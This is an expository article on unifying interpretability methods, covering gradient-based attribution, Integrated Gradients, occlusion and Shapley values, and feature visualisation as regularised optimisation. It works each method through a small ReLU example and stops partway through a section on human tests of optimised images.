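# Unifying frameworks for interpretability methods: regularised optimisation, Shapley values and gradient-based attribution

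## What interpretability methods compute and what unifying them could mean

Interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes and why it produces the outputs it does. A network is a mathematical function with a very large number of weights, which are set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. The trained network may label photographs very well, but a person reading its weights one by one would learn almost nothing about why it labelled a particular photograph "Labrador retriever". During the 2010s researchers proposed dozens of methods for explaining such outputs. Some were based on calculus, some on game theory, and some were motivated by a wish for cleaner pictures. Several groups then noticed how much these methods had in common and tried to show that many of them are versions of a single method.

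Whether they succeeded matters to anyone who has to act on an explanation. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that methods that score the parts of an input take little compute to run at scale and are common in debugging, but warn that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six such methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction fell below 0.5. Some of the methods must be wrong if they are all estimating one quantity, but they may all be right if they measure different quantities.

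### A network as a function

We can write the network as a function f that takes an input x = (x1, ..., xn) and returns one or more numbers. An image classifier, for example, takes pixel values and returns one score per class. Each xi is an *input feature*, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table. The network computes its output through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). It keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its graph is flat up to a corner at z = 0 and then slopes upward. That corner causes most of the odd behaviour in the examples below.

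A *unit* is any part of the network whose activity a researcher can measure, such as a single neuron, an output score or a channel. In an image network, a channel is one detector applied at every position in the picture.

The *gradient* of f with respect to the input is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xi. Each measures how fast the output changes when xi changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Backpropagation computes all of them in one backward pass by applying the chain rule from the output back to the input. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, but the methods here hold the weights fixed and differentiate with respect to the input.

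### Two questions, and one word for both

*Feature Visualization* (Olah and colleagues, 2017) describes two main threads of interpretability research, feature visualisation and attribution. *Feature visualisation* shows what a unit, such as a neuron or a class score, responds to in general, by producing an input that strongly activates it. *Attribution* explains a single output by scoring how much each feature of the given input contributed to it. For an image classifier, feature visualisation produces a new image, while attribution produces a list of n numbers for an existing one. A feature visualisation does not supply an attribution because, as *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) points out, knowing what a network detects does not explain how it combines those pieces into a decision.

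The two nonetheless use similar computations. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) did both with the gradient of a class score with respect to the image. To picture a class, they started from an all-zero image and repeatedly adjusted it along the gradient to reach a high score, with a penalty on large pixel values. To explain one photograph, they computed the gradient once, at that photograph, and displayed its size at each pixel as a heatmap, which they called a saliency map.

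Papers also use the word "feature" inconsistently. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, use it for pixels in an image and tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, use it for patterns of activity inside the network. *Feature Visualization* uses it for whatever a unit responds to, and mentions that attribution has also been called "feature visualization". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that researchers sometimes mean a component of the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. Even within the network, the word has several meanings, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*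 (2026) lists four, from individual neurons to the nodes of a circuit. From here on, "feature" on its own means an input feature, except in the phrase "feature visualisation".

### Four attribution methods on one small function

Two inputs are enough to tell attribution methods apart. Let

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

A network with one neuron, two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Its output is zero until the sum of the inputs exceeds 1, then increases by the same amount as the sum. At the input (2, 1), the output is 2. How much of that 2 is due to x1, and how much to x2?

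The simplest attribution is the gradient, ∂f/∂xi at the input. At (2, 1) the sum inside the ReLU is positive, so both derivatives are 1 and the attribution is (1, 1). Simonyan and colleagues read a large derivative as marking a pixel that needs little change to affect the score a lot. The gradient describes the effect of small changes but doesn't account for how big x1 and x2 are. Simonyan and colleagues' maps also drop its sign.

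Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use an investment example to show that the gradient can rank features differently from their contributions to the output. In their example, capital after ten years is 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, and an investor puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar would return more in the second investment. But of the final $115,000, the first investment supplied $105,000 and the second $10,000 (the paper misprints the last figure as $1,000). Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a *local* attribution, and reserve *global* for scores that describe a feature's effect on the output compared with its absence.

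In the investment example, multiplying each derivative by its input turns the local figures into the global ones. For networks, this method is called Gradient × Input, and its scores are xi · ∂f/∂xi. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, report that the multiplication substantially improves saliency maps, and interpret the product as a first-order estimate of how setting the input to zero would change the output. On the small function, it gives (2 × 1, 1 × 1) = (2, 1). These scores add up to 3, more than the whole output, because the estimate extends the slope at (2, 1) all the way to zero, whereas the function goes flat once x1 + x2 drops to 1.

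Gradient-based attributions can also miss an input's effect entirely where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so both the gradient and Gradient × Input assign x an attribution of zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

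That objection already involves comparing the input with x = 0. Sundararajan and colleagues build such a comparison into the definition of attribution. They argue that people who blame an outcome on a cause have the absence of that cause in mind, so a method needs a *baseline*, a reference input x′ that represents the absence of features. They suggest a black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text. Sarpong and Commey list other choices in use, including the average of the data and a blurred copy of the image. For the small function, we use the baseline (0, 0), where the output is ReLU(−1) = 0.

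With a baseline in hand, Sundararajan and colleagues replace the derivative at one point by its average along the straight line from baseline to input. This is Integrated Gradients:

IG_i = (xi − x′i) × ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

For the small function, the line consists of the points (2α, α). The sum inside the ReLU is 3α − 1, which is negative for the first third of the line and positive afterwards. Both derivatives are therefore 0 on the first third and 1 on the rest, so each averages 2/3. The attribution is (2 × 2/3, 1 × 2/3) = (4/3, 2/3).

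Those two numbers add up to exactly 2, which is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, f(x) − f(x′). Attributions that sum to this difference satisfy *completeness*. Integrated Gradients attributions always do, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in output (the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied to a path). Other authors call this property local accuracy, efficiency or summation-to-delta. It is a useful check on the arithmetic, especially where the output is a quantity like an insurance premium, but it doesn't determine the attributions uniquely, since (2, 0), (0, 2) and (100, −98) are also complete for this example.

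Occlusion, the last of the four methods, needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In one picture, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". Ancona and colleagues use a version that sets one feature at a time to its baseline value of zero and scores it as f(x) − f(x with xi = 0). On the small function, setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 2, to f(0, 1) = 0, and setting x2 to zero lowers it by 1, to f(2, 0) = 1, so occlusion gives (2, 1).

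This also comes to 3 because occlusion counts the joint effect of x1 and x2 twice. Alone, x1 yields an output of 1 and x2 yields 0. The remaining 1 appears only when both are present, so removing either feature removes it.

| Method | Score for feature i | Attribution at (2, 1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xi at the input | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Gradient × Input | xi · ∂f/∂xi at the input | (2, 1) | 3 |
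| Integrated Gradients | (xi − x′i) · average of ∂f/∂xi from baseline to input | (4/3, 2/3) | 2 |
| Occlusion | f(x) − f(x with xi at its baseline) | (2, 1) | 3 |

Two agreements in the table are coincidences. The gradient sums to 2, the same as the output, but at the input (3, 1) it still sums to 2 while the output is 3. Integrated Gradients gives (9/4, 3/4) there, which sums to 3, as it must. Gradient × Input and occlusion match at (2, 1) because removing either feature alone does not take the function past its corner. They differ at (2, 0.5), where Gradient × Input gives (2, 0.5) and occlusion gives (1.5, 0.5).

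### Four things "unify" can mean

The four methods give three different answers, even on a function this simple. A claim to have unified such methods can mean several things, and the literature does not always distinguish between them.

Unifying interpretability methods can mean finding one formula that covers them all, with different settings for each. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) argue that such a formula covers eight methods, including all four in the table. Each method, they argue, fits a simple model to the network around the input, and the methods differ only in which altered inputs they use for the fit and how they measure the mismatch between the simple model and the network.

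A second way to unify attribution methods is to list the properties that any acceptable attribution must have and prove which methods satisfy them. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), by Lundberg and Lee, requires completeness, which it calls local accuracy, and two other properties, and shows that only the Shapley values satisfy all three. A feature's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders of adding the features. This kind of unification is stricter than a shared formula because it rules out some methods, whereas a formula with enough settings can fit every method.

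Alternatively, the methods may share one computation. Ancona and colleagues show that a single modified chain rule yields four gradient-based methods, including DeepLIFT and LRP, which pass scores backwards through the network layer by layer. A programmer can switch between the four by swapping one function in standard software. Zhang and colleagues find that researchers use the same techniques (perturbation, gradients and linear approximation) to attribute an output to input features, training examples or components of the model. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proposes feature removal as another shared mechanism and claims to cover more methods than Lundberg and Lee or Ancona and colleagues did.

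Finally, "unify" can mean that the methods estimate the same quantity, so that a disagreement between two of them would show that at least one was inaccurate. Users would want this kind of unification most, but it is the hardest to establish. Methods can share a computation without estimating the same quantity. In their saliency paper, Simonyan and colleagues used the same gradient both to generate a typical image of a class and to explain the classification of a single photograph.

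A shared formula doesn't deliver it either. Ancona and colleagues point out that one can rewrite occlusion as the input times an average derivative. With a zero baseline, three of the four methods then take the form

score for feature i = xi × (average of ∂f/∂xi over some set of points).

Gradient × Input takes the derivative at the input alone. Integrated Gradients averages it along the line from (0, 0) to the input, where all features grow together. Occlusion averages it along the line where only xi grows and the other features already have their final values. On the small function, the occlusion line for x1 runs from (0, 1) to (2, 1). The derivative is 1 along the whole line, so the score is 2 × 1 = 2. Under Integrated Gradients, the average derivative is 2/3, so the score is 2 × 2/3 = 4/3.

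Which values are valid depends on the question, even when the formula is the same. If someone wants to know how far the output would fall if x1 alone were missing, the answer is 2, the entire output, and 4/3 is wrong. If they want to divide the output of 2 between the two inputs, (4/3, 2/3) is a possible division, but (2, 1) is not, because its values add up to 3.

Even a single method can give different attributions under different settings. Sarpong and Commey apply Integrated Gradients to the function x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), the attribution is (1/2, 1/2), because both factors rise together and split the credit for the whole product. From the baseline (1, 0), it is (0, 1), because x1 is already in place and only x2 changes. Both results are correct for their baselines. A proof that two methods are instances of one formula therefore doesn't establish that a user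 can substitute one for the other, and the user also has to check their settings.

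## Olah and colleagues: visualising a unit as regularised optimisation

Most methods of feature visualisation find their input by solving a problem of the same shape:

x* = the x that maximises a(x) − λR(x).

Here a(x) is the activity of the unit, R(x) is a regulariser that grows as the input becomes less acceptable, and λ sets the regulariser's weight. The usual way to search for x* is gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves x a small step along the gradient of the whole expression with respect to x. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues observe that most notable papers in the area offer a new approach to regularisation as one of their main points. They unify the field by placing these approaches on a spectrum from weak to strong regularisation.

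The small function from the previous section shows why R has to be there at all. Take ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) as the unit and the sum of squares as the regulariser:

maximise ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − λ(x1² + x2²).

With λ = 0 the problem has no solution, because the output keeps rising as the inputs grow. With λ = 0.1, the derivative of the objective with respect to each input is 1 − 0.2xi wherever the ReLU is active, which is zero at xi = 5. The solution is therefore (5, 5), where the unit's output is 9, the penalty is 5 and the objective is 4. For any λ below 0.5, each coordinate of the solution is 1/(2λ), so halving λ to 0.05 gives (10, 10). Above λ = 0.5, the penalty exceeds the unit's output for every nonzero input, so the best input is the blank one, (0, 0).

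So λ, not the network, determines the size of the answer. The proportions reflect the network's two equal weights only because the penalty treats both inputs alike. If the penalty on x2 is four times as large, as in 0.1(x1² + 4x2²), the answer for the same unit becomes (5, 1.25).

Gradient ascent from (0, 0) never reaches (5, 5), because at (0, 0) the sum inside the ReLU is −1, so the unit's derivative is zero, and the slope of the penalty is zero too. From (1, 1), with a step size of 1, each coordinate goes 1, 1.8, 2.44, 2.95 and so on towards 5. Simonyan and colleagues started from an all-zero image and still got recognisable classes, presumably because a large network, unlike a single ReLU, always has some units that are active on a blank image.

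### What to maximise

Any activity that has a derivative can serve as a(x). Olah and colleagues list five objectives for an image classifier.

| Objective | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel's activity at one position |
| Channel | One channel's activity at all positions |
| Layer ("DeepDream") | The squares of all activities in a layer |
| Class score | The score of one class before the softmax |
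| Class probability | The probability of one class after the softmax |

Olah and colleagues made most of their published images with the channel objective. The layer objective strengthens whatever the layer already responds to, rather than targeting a particular unit.

The last two rows give very different pictures, although they look nearly interchangeable. The softmax turns class scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If there are two classes and both scores are 0, each class has probability 0.5. Raising the first score to 4.6 lifts the first class's probability to 0.99, but so does lowering the second score to −4.6, which an image can do without containing anything of the first class. Simonyan and colleagues gave this as their reason for maximising the score before the softmax. They also found the images optimised for probability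 less striking, as did Olah and colleagues.

Olah and colleagues also mention another possible explanation, that the softmax is hard to optimise through. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, show that the gradient of a class's probability contains that same probability as a factor. With 1,000 classes, the probability may start near 0.001, which makes the gradient so small that the search barely moves. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes the factor, and Nguyen and colleagues report that this works well. Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent method and saw no improvement over raw probabilities, so the cause remains unsettled.

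Maximising the score before the softmax also has a drawback. An image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" is likely to score highly for "impala" as well, since the two antelopes look alike, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that such an image may miss whatever is unique to the hartebeest unit. The score is the right objective for finding what excites a unit, but the softmax can be worth using, despite its problems, to find what sets one class apart from similar ones.

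### From a fixed norm to image priors

The technique goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), who called it activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They worked with small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They fixed the norm of the input (the square root of the sum of squares) instead of subtracting a penalty, rescaling the image after every gradient step to the average norm of the training examples. This has nearly the same effect as a penalty. On the small function, a fixed norm of √50, about 7.07, gives (5, 5) again.

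Erhan and colleagues repeated each search from nine random images and were surprised to find that most starts led to roughly the same pattern. They inferred that a unit's response might have a single dominant peak, at least in networks of this kind. If so, one image would be a fair summary of a unit.

Simonyan and colleagues then applied the idea to a network trained on 1.2 million photographs, using the squared penalty above. That penalty has no term for the relationship between neighbouring pixels, which strongly affects whether a picture is recognisable.

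Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) supplied such a term in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, for a slightly different task. They took the activity that a photograph produces in some layer and, starting from noise, searched for an image that produces the same activity, to see how much of the photograph the layer retains. They used two regularisers. The first sums the sixth powers of the pixel values, so it barely penalises values inside the normal range but heavily penalises values outside it. A pixel at twice the limit adds 64 times as much penalty as a pixel at the limit. The second, total variation, sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, raised to a power β.

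The choice of β is a compromise. If brightness changes by 1 across an edge, the penalty with β = 1 is 1 whether the change is a single jump or ten steps of 0.1. With β = 2, the penalty is still 1 for the jump but only 0.1 for the ten steps combined, which favours gradual changes. Mahendran and Vedaldi found isolated spikes in their reconstructions at β = 1 and washed-out edges at β = 2.

A year later, Mahendran and Vedaldi published their own unification, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (2015), which keeps the regularisers fixed and changes the objective. Matching the network's activity for a photograph gives inversion, as before. Maximising one component gives activation maximisation. Maximising whatever is already active for a given photograph gives what they call caricaturisation, which exaggerates the photograph's patterns. They also show how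 to include style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, by adding a further regulariser. One algorithm handles all of these with nearly the same parameter values. Olah and colleagues' spectrum concerns the regulariser, R, so the two schemes complement each other quite well.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, replaced the explicit penalty with an operation applied to the image after each gradient step. The operation could shrink all pixel values, blur the image, set the smallest pixels to zero, or set to zero the pixels that contribute least to the unit. They estimate that contribution by Gradient × Input, so their visualisation method contains an attribution method. Some operations do not correspond to any penalty R. When one does, the penalty also depends on the step size. On the small function, shrinking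 the input by one sixth after every step of size 1 leads to (5, 5), but the same shrinkage with steps of size 0.5 leads to (2.5, 2.5).

Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four, because they found that the resulting styles of picture complemented each other. This is sensible practice, but it made human judgement about which pictures look informative part of the method.

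### Where the noise comes from

On a real image network, unregularised ascent fills the picture with fine-grained noise. Nguyen and colleagues started from a random image and raised a classifier's "bell pepper" score until the network labelled the result a bell pepper, though no person would recognise a pepper in it. Such images are closely related to adversarial examples, which are pictures with small, structured changes that make a network mislabel them.

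An image can be treated as a sum of waves of brightness. Low frequencies are slow changes, such as the shift from sky to ground, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, and the optimised noise has far more energy at high frequencies than they do.

Olah and colleagues attribute an important part of this to strided convolution and pooling, two operations that shrink the image as it passes through the network. A convolution applies the same small set of weights to many windows of the image, and a stride of 2 skips every other position. In a row of pixels, windows three pixels wide with a stride of 2 cover pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 lie in two windows, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 lie in only one. Backpropagation adds up the gradients from every window a pixel lies in, so if all the weights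 are equal, the gradient along the row alternates 1, 2, 1, 2. In two dimensions, this makes a checkerboard. Max pooling makes the gradient even more uneven. It passes on only the largest value in each window, so during backpropagation that one pixel receives the whole gradient and its neighbours receive none. Gradient ascent then adds these patterns to the image at every step.

Yosinski and colleagues offer another hypothesis for the noise. In the first layer of their networks, the five edge detectors with the lowest frequencies had an average activity of 90, against 5.4 for the five with the highest. To use both kinds, the next layer probably needs larger weights on the weaker detectors, and these weights multiply the gradient on its way back to the pixels. Yosinski and colleagues call this explanation tentative, and Olah and colleagues say that nobody fully understands the noise. The two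 accounts are compatible, and in both the noise comes from how the gradient reaches the pixels.

### The spectrum of regularisers

At the weak end of Olah and colleagues' spectrum there is no regulariser, and the search produces the noise just described. At the strong end, the search considers only real photographs from a dataset and returns those that activate the unit most. The same formula covers this case if R is zero for every image in the dataset and infinite for every other image. Three families of regulariser lie between these two ends.

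Frequency penalties reduce the noise directly. Total variation does this through R, and blurring the image after each step does it through the update. Olah and colleagues note that blurring amounts to a squared penalty on each wave in the image, with a larger penalty on higher frequencies. The example that ended at (5, 1.25) works this way if x1 stands for a low-frequency wave and x2 for a high-frequency one. Edges also contain high frequencies, so the penalty fades fur, text and outlines along with the noise. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but largely spares its edges, reduces this problem slightly.

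Transformation robustness changes the objective and leaves the penalty as it is. Before each gradient step, the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly and at random. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's formulation, the search then maximises the unit's average activity over all the shifted copies. A noise pattern that depends on exact alignment with the pixel grid loses its effect after a one-pixel shift, whereas a picture of an eye still shows an eye. Olah and colleagues say that even small transformations help a lot. The transformations also reduce the unit's activity somewhat. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues removed them from Olah and colleagues' method on one network. The class score the method reached rose from 3.2 to 12.4, but the images moved further from natural ones by both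 of the paper's measures.

Learned priors replace these rules of thumb with a model of what images look like. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues describe in most detail, a generator network turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. The search adjusts those numbers instead of the pixels, so every candidate is an image the generator can produce. These methods give the most photorealistic results, but it is hard to tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator.

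Nguyen and colleagues tested how much their generator influences the images it produces. They trained a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped, then visualised it with a generator trained on normal photographs. The images had the swapped colours, so the generator had not overridden what the classifier had learned. This is reassuring about colour, but it doesn't show whether an ear or a background in another image came from the generator.

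Dataset examples don't have this problem, since each one is a real photograph, but they don't separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. If a unit's best photographs all show a bird on a branch, we can't tell from them whether it responds to the bird or the branch. The examples can also be too few to show everything a unit responds to. Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose nine strongest training images would suggest that it detects dog faces. It also responded to flowers on a blanket, which were partly visible in the optimised images but absent from all nine photographs.

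Weak regularisation produces patterns that do drive the unit but may never occur in use, whereas strong regularisation produces realistic scenes in which some of the content may be irrelevant. No strength of regularisation is correct in general, and the choice depends on whether the concern is an attacker's input or ordinary photographs.

### Searching in a decorrelated basis

Olah and colleagues got their largest improvement from a technique that is hard to place on the spectrum. Instead of searching over the image's pixels, they searched over the amplitudes of the waves that make it up, known as Fourier coefficients. Pixels in photographs are strongly correlated because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, whereas Fourier coefficients are close to uncorrelated.

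1. Store the image as a list of adjustable numbers z, one for each wave and colour channel.
2. Multiply each number by a fixed weight w that falls with frequency, chosen so that all frequencies have equal energy in the new units.
3. Convert the weighted waves into pixels with the inverse Fourier transform, and mix the colour channels with a fixed matrix, computed from the colour correlations in the training photographs.
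4. Transform the picture at random, run the network on it, and backpropagate the gradient all the way to z.
5. Take a step on z, and repeat.

The weight w scales both the gradient that reaches z, by the chain rule, and the effect of a change in z on the picture. Under plain gradient ascent, a wave with w = 1/2 therefore changes a quarter as fast as a wave with w = 1.

Olah and colleagues optimised their published images for 2,560 steps at a learning rate of 0.05, using Adam, a variant of gradient ascent that adapts the step size for each number separately. At every step they padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, scaled it by a factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding.

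Changing the units of a search in this way is called preconditioning, and Olah and colleagues doubt that it is a regulariser. It changes the direction and speed of the search but leaves every maximum where it was. If there are many local maxima, it may also change which one the search reaches. With all other regularisers turned off, preconditioning still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, as a regulariser would. But ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that it was moving towards a good result slowly. The abstract of *Feature Visualization* leans towards slow optimisation as the explanation, since it describes visualisations as often limited by optimisation problems that standard techniques can solve.

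The small function shows how both observations can be true. λ is still 0.1, the search starts at (1, 1) with a step size of 1, and x2 has a weight of 1/2, so it moves at a quarter of the speed. After ten steps the search has reached about (4.57, 2.61), and if it stopped there, x2 would seem to have been penalised. After a hundred steps it is at (5.00, 4.98), almost the same as without preconditioning. With λ = 0 the search never converges. x1 grows four times as fast as x2 for as long as the program runs, and the proportions of the result come entirely from the preconditioner.

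The unification fits the published pictures awkwardly, because the formula a(x) − λR(x) describes the optimum a search is heading towards, while the pictures show where the search stopped. Olah and colleagues report that ordinary gradient ascent in pixel space was still far from finished at that point. The techniques that people group as regularisation also act on different parts of the problem.

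| Technique | What it changes | Does the best input change? |
|---|---|---|
| Squared or total-variation penalty | The penalty R | Yes |
| Jitter, rotation, scaling | The objective, now an average over altered copies | Yes |
| Generator network | The set of inputs under search | Yes |
| Clipping pixels after each step | The update rule | There may be no fixed objective to compare |
| Preconditioning | The route of the search | No, but the input reached may change |

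One can still call all five regularisation in the loose sense that they make the pictures look better. But two researchers who agree on the unit, the objective and R can publish different images because they used different bases or stopped at different steps, and the formula doesn't include those choices. A complete description of a feature visualisation has to include the basis, the optimiser and the number of steps.

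### More than one image per unit

A single optimised image also shows only one of the inputs that can produce a high output, whatever the choice of R. On the small function, every input with x1 + x2 = 10 gives an output of 9, including (10, 0) and (0, 10). The squared penalty selects (5, 5) because it is the smallest of them, but a reader who sees only (5, 5) can't tell that the unit needs only x1 or x2 to be large.

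Olah and colleagues' remedy is to optimise several images together and reward them for differing. They measure difference with a Gram matrix, which they take from work on style transfer. For one image and one layer, the entry for channels i and j is

G(i, j) = the sum, over all positions, of (activity of channel i) × (activity of channel j).

An entry in the matrix is large when its two channels are active in the same places, wherever those places are in the image. The matrix therefore records texture and style but not layout. If one image activates only channel 1 and another only channel 2, their matrices share no non-zero entries, so the cosine similarity between them (the normalised dot product, with each matrix written as one long list) is 0. If the second image has the same combinations of activity as the first but in different places, the similarity is 1. The diversity term is minus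 the sum of these similarities over all pairs of images, and the search maximises it jointly with the unit's activity.

The diversity term can change what a unit appears to detect. Olah and colleagues optimised an image for a unit in the middle of the GoogLeNet classifier, and it showed two eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. When they added the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward-curving edges, which suggested that the unit responded to fur texture instead. Photographs from the dataset were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of dog fur. Optimised images for another unit showed cats, foxes and car bodies. Olah and colleagues took such mixtures as a sign that single neurons may not be the right parts of a network to study.

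The diversity term can also mislead. It sometimes introduces irrelevant objects, such as stray eyes, and the images may not differ in ways that a person would find natural. For a unit that responds to balls, one might like to see footballs and golf balls separately, but the Gram matrix does not guarantee that. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) developed the idea further by searching for batches of images that activate a unit strongly while being as distinct as possible, to find out which changes have little effect on the unit's response.

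### Methods since 2017

Olah and colleagues' recipe worked on GoogLeNet, but Fel and colleagues found that it fails on more recent architectures, however many transformations one adds. They measured much more high-frequency energy in images optimised for a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, than in real photographs. They did not see this excess with older networks. Preconditioning only slows the growth of high frequencies, which still seem to build up eventually in these newer networks.

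Their alternative, MACO, replaces the penalty with a constraint. Each wave in an image has a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and lets the search adjust only the phases. Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitudes because people recognise objects mainly by phase. High-frequency noise cannot build up, because the magnitude at each frequency never changes. MACO has no λ to tune and needs only two transformations (random crops and added noise) and 256 steps.

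An analogue on the small function is to fix the sizes of x1 and x2 at, say, 3 and 1, and search only over their signs, which gives (3, 1). The proportions come from the photographs, and the unit determines only the signs. In a real image the phases carry far more information than two signs do, but the photographs still fix the sizes and the unit determines only the phases.

On three networks, MACO's images were closer to real photographs of each class than the older Fourier method's, by both of the distance measures Fel and colleagues used. Other classifiers also recognised them more often. For images optimised on a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, a separate classifier assigned 90% of MACO's images to the intended class, compared with 20% of the older method's. But when Fel and colleagues removed the crops and the noise from MACO, the class score more than doubled and the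 images became less realistic. The trade-off between class score and realism along Olah and colleagues' spectrum therefore remains even in a method with no explicit penalty. Fel and colleagues also concede that a unit may respond to something whose frequencies are unlike those of natural photographs, which MACO could not draw.

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report that both MACO and the older Fourier method give repetitive, hard-to-read patterns on modern networks. They collect real images relevant to the unit, record how strongly each channel responds across them, and search for an image whose channels show the same distribution of responses, rather than one that maximises activity. A picture crammed with twenty copies of a dog's nose would activate a dog unit strongly, but its distribution of activity would not match that of any real dog photograph. For units inside the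 network, they use an attribution method to weight each response by its relevance to the unit, so that grass does not appear in the picture of a beak. In the general formula, they change a(x) and keep two penalties, total variation and the squared norm. The result depends on the choice of reference images, which puts VITAL near the dataset end of the spectrum.

*Probing the Probes* (2025) still uses the 2017 recipe, to visualise directions in a network's activity that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "pool table". Its objective is the similarity between the network's activity on the image and the chosen direction, and it uses the same random transformations as Olah and colleagues.

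The newest general account treats the explanation of a unit as a whole distribution of images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, begin with p(x), the distribution of natural images, and ask for the distribution closest to it in which the unit's average activity reaches a given level. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The solution is

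q(x) proportional to p(x) · exp(β a(x)),

where a larger β demands more activity. Taking logarithms shows that the single most probable image under q maximises a(x) − λR(x), with R(x) = −log p(x) and λ = 1/β. Olah and colleagues' formula therefore reappears as a special case, and every regulariser becomes a rough guess at what natural images are like. Nguyen and colleagues had already read regularisers in this way: the squared penalty, for instance, corresponds to a bell-shaped distribution around a blank image.

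Zhou and colleagues object to reporting only the most probable image. On the small function with λ = 0.1, the corresponding distribution peaks at (5, 5), and samples scatter around that point with a standard deviation of about 2.2 in each coordinate. Many samples land near the peak when there are only two inputs, but with 100,000 inputs and the same scatter in each, a typical sample lies about 700 units away and practically none land close, so the peak does not resemble a typical sample. They also argue that searching a dataset for photographs above some threshold of activity tends to return images that barely pass it, and that a small change in the threshold can replace many of them.

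Zhou and colleagues draw samples from q with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it in stages, and they add a push towards higher activity at each stage. They tested the method on 100 units that a second network had extracted from DINOv3, a recent vision model, by breaking a layer's activity into simpler parts. At similar levels of activity, their images averaged 0.58 on an automatic measure of image quality and MACO's averaged 0.42. Raters in a small blinded study also found their images clearer. But the quality measure gives higher scores to natural-looking pictures, which the diffusion model produces whatever the unit does, so part of the advantage would remain even if the images were no more faithful to the unit. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that a prior built from natural images may hide unnatural-looking evidence that the model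 relies on. Olah and colleagues raised much the same worry about learned priors in 2017.

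## Tests of what optimised images reveal

According to *Feature Visualization*, optimising images is useful even when photographs are available, since it can distinguish what makes a unit respond from what only tends to appear alongside it. For the unit whose most activating photographs all show a bird on a branch, an optimised image should show whether the bird or the branch causes the activation. Someone who knows this should be able to predict how the unit responds to new photographs. Barez and colleagues measure an explanation's usefulness by how much it improves such predictions, which they calculate as the probability that a person predicts the model correctly with the explanation minus the probability without it.

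### Predicting which photograph activates a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran the first such test on units inside a network, using channels of GoogLeNet. Participants saw nine reference images that activate a channel strongly and nine that activate it as little as possible. The references were either images optimised with Olah and colleagues' recipe or photographs from ImageNet, GoogLeNet's training dataset. Participants then chose which of two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, activates the channel strongly. Guessing would be right half the time.

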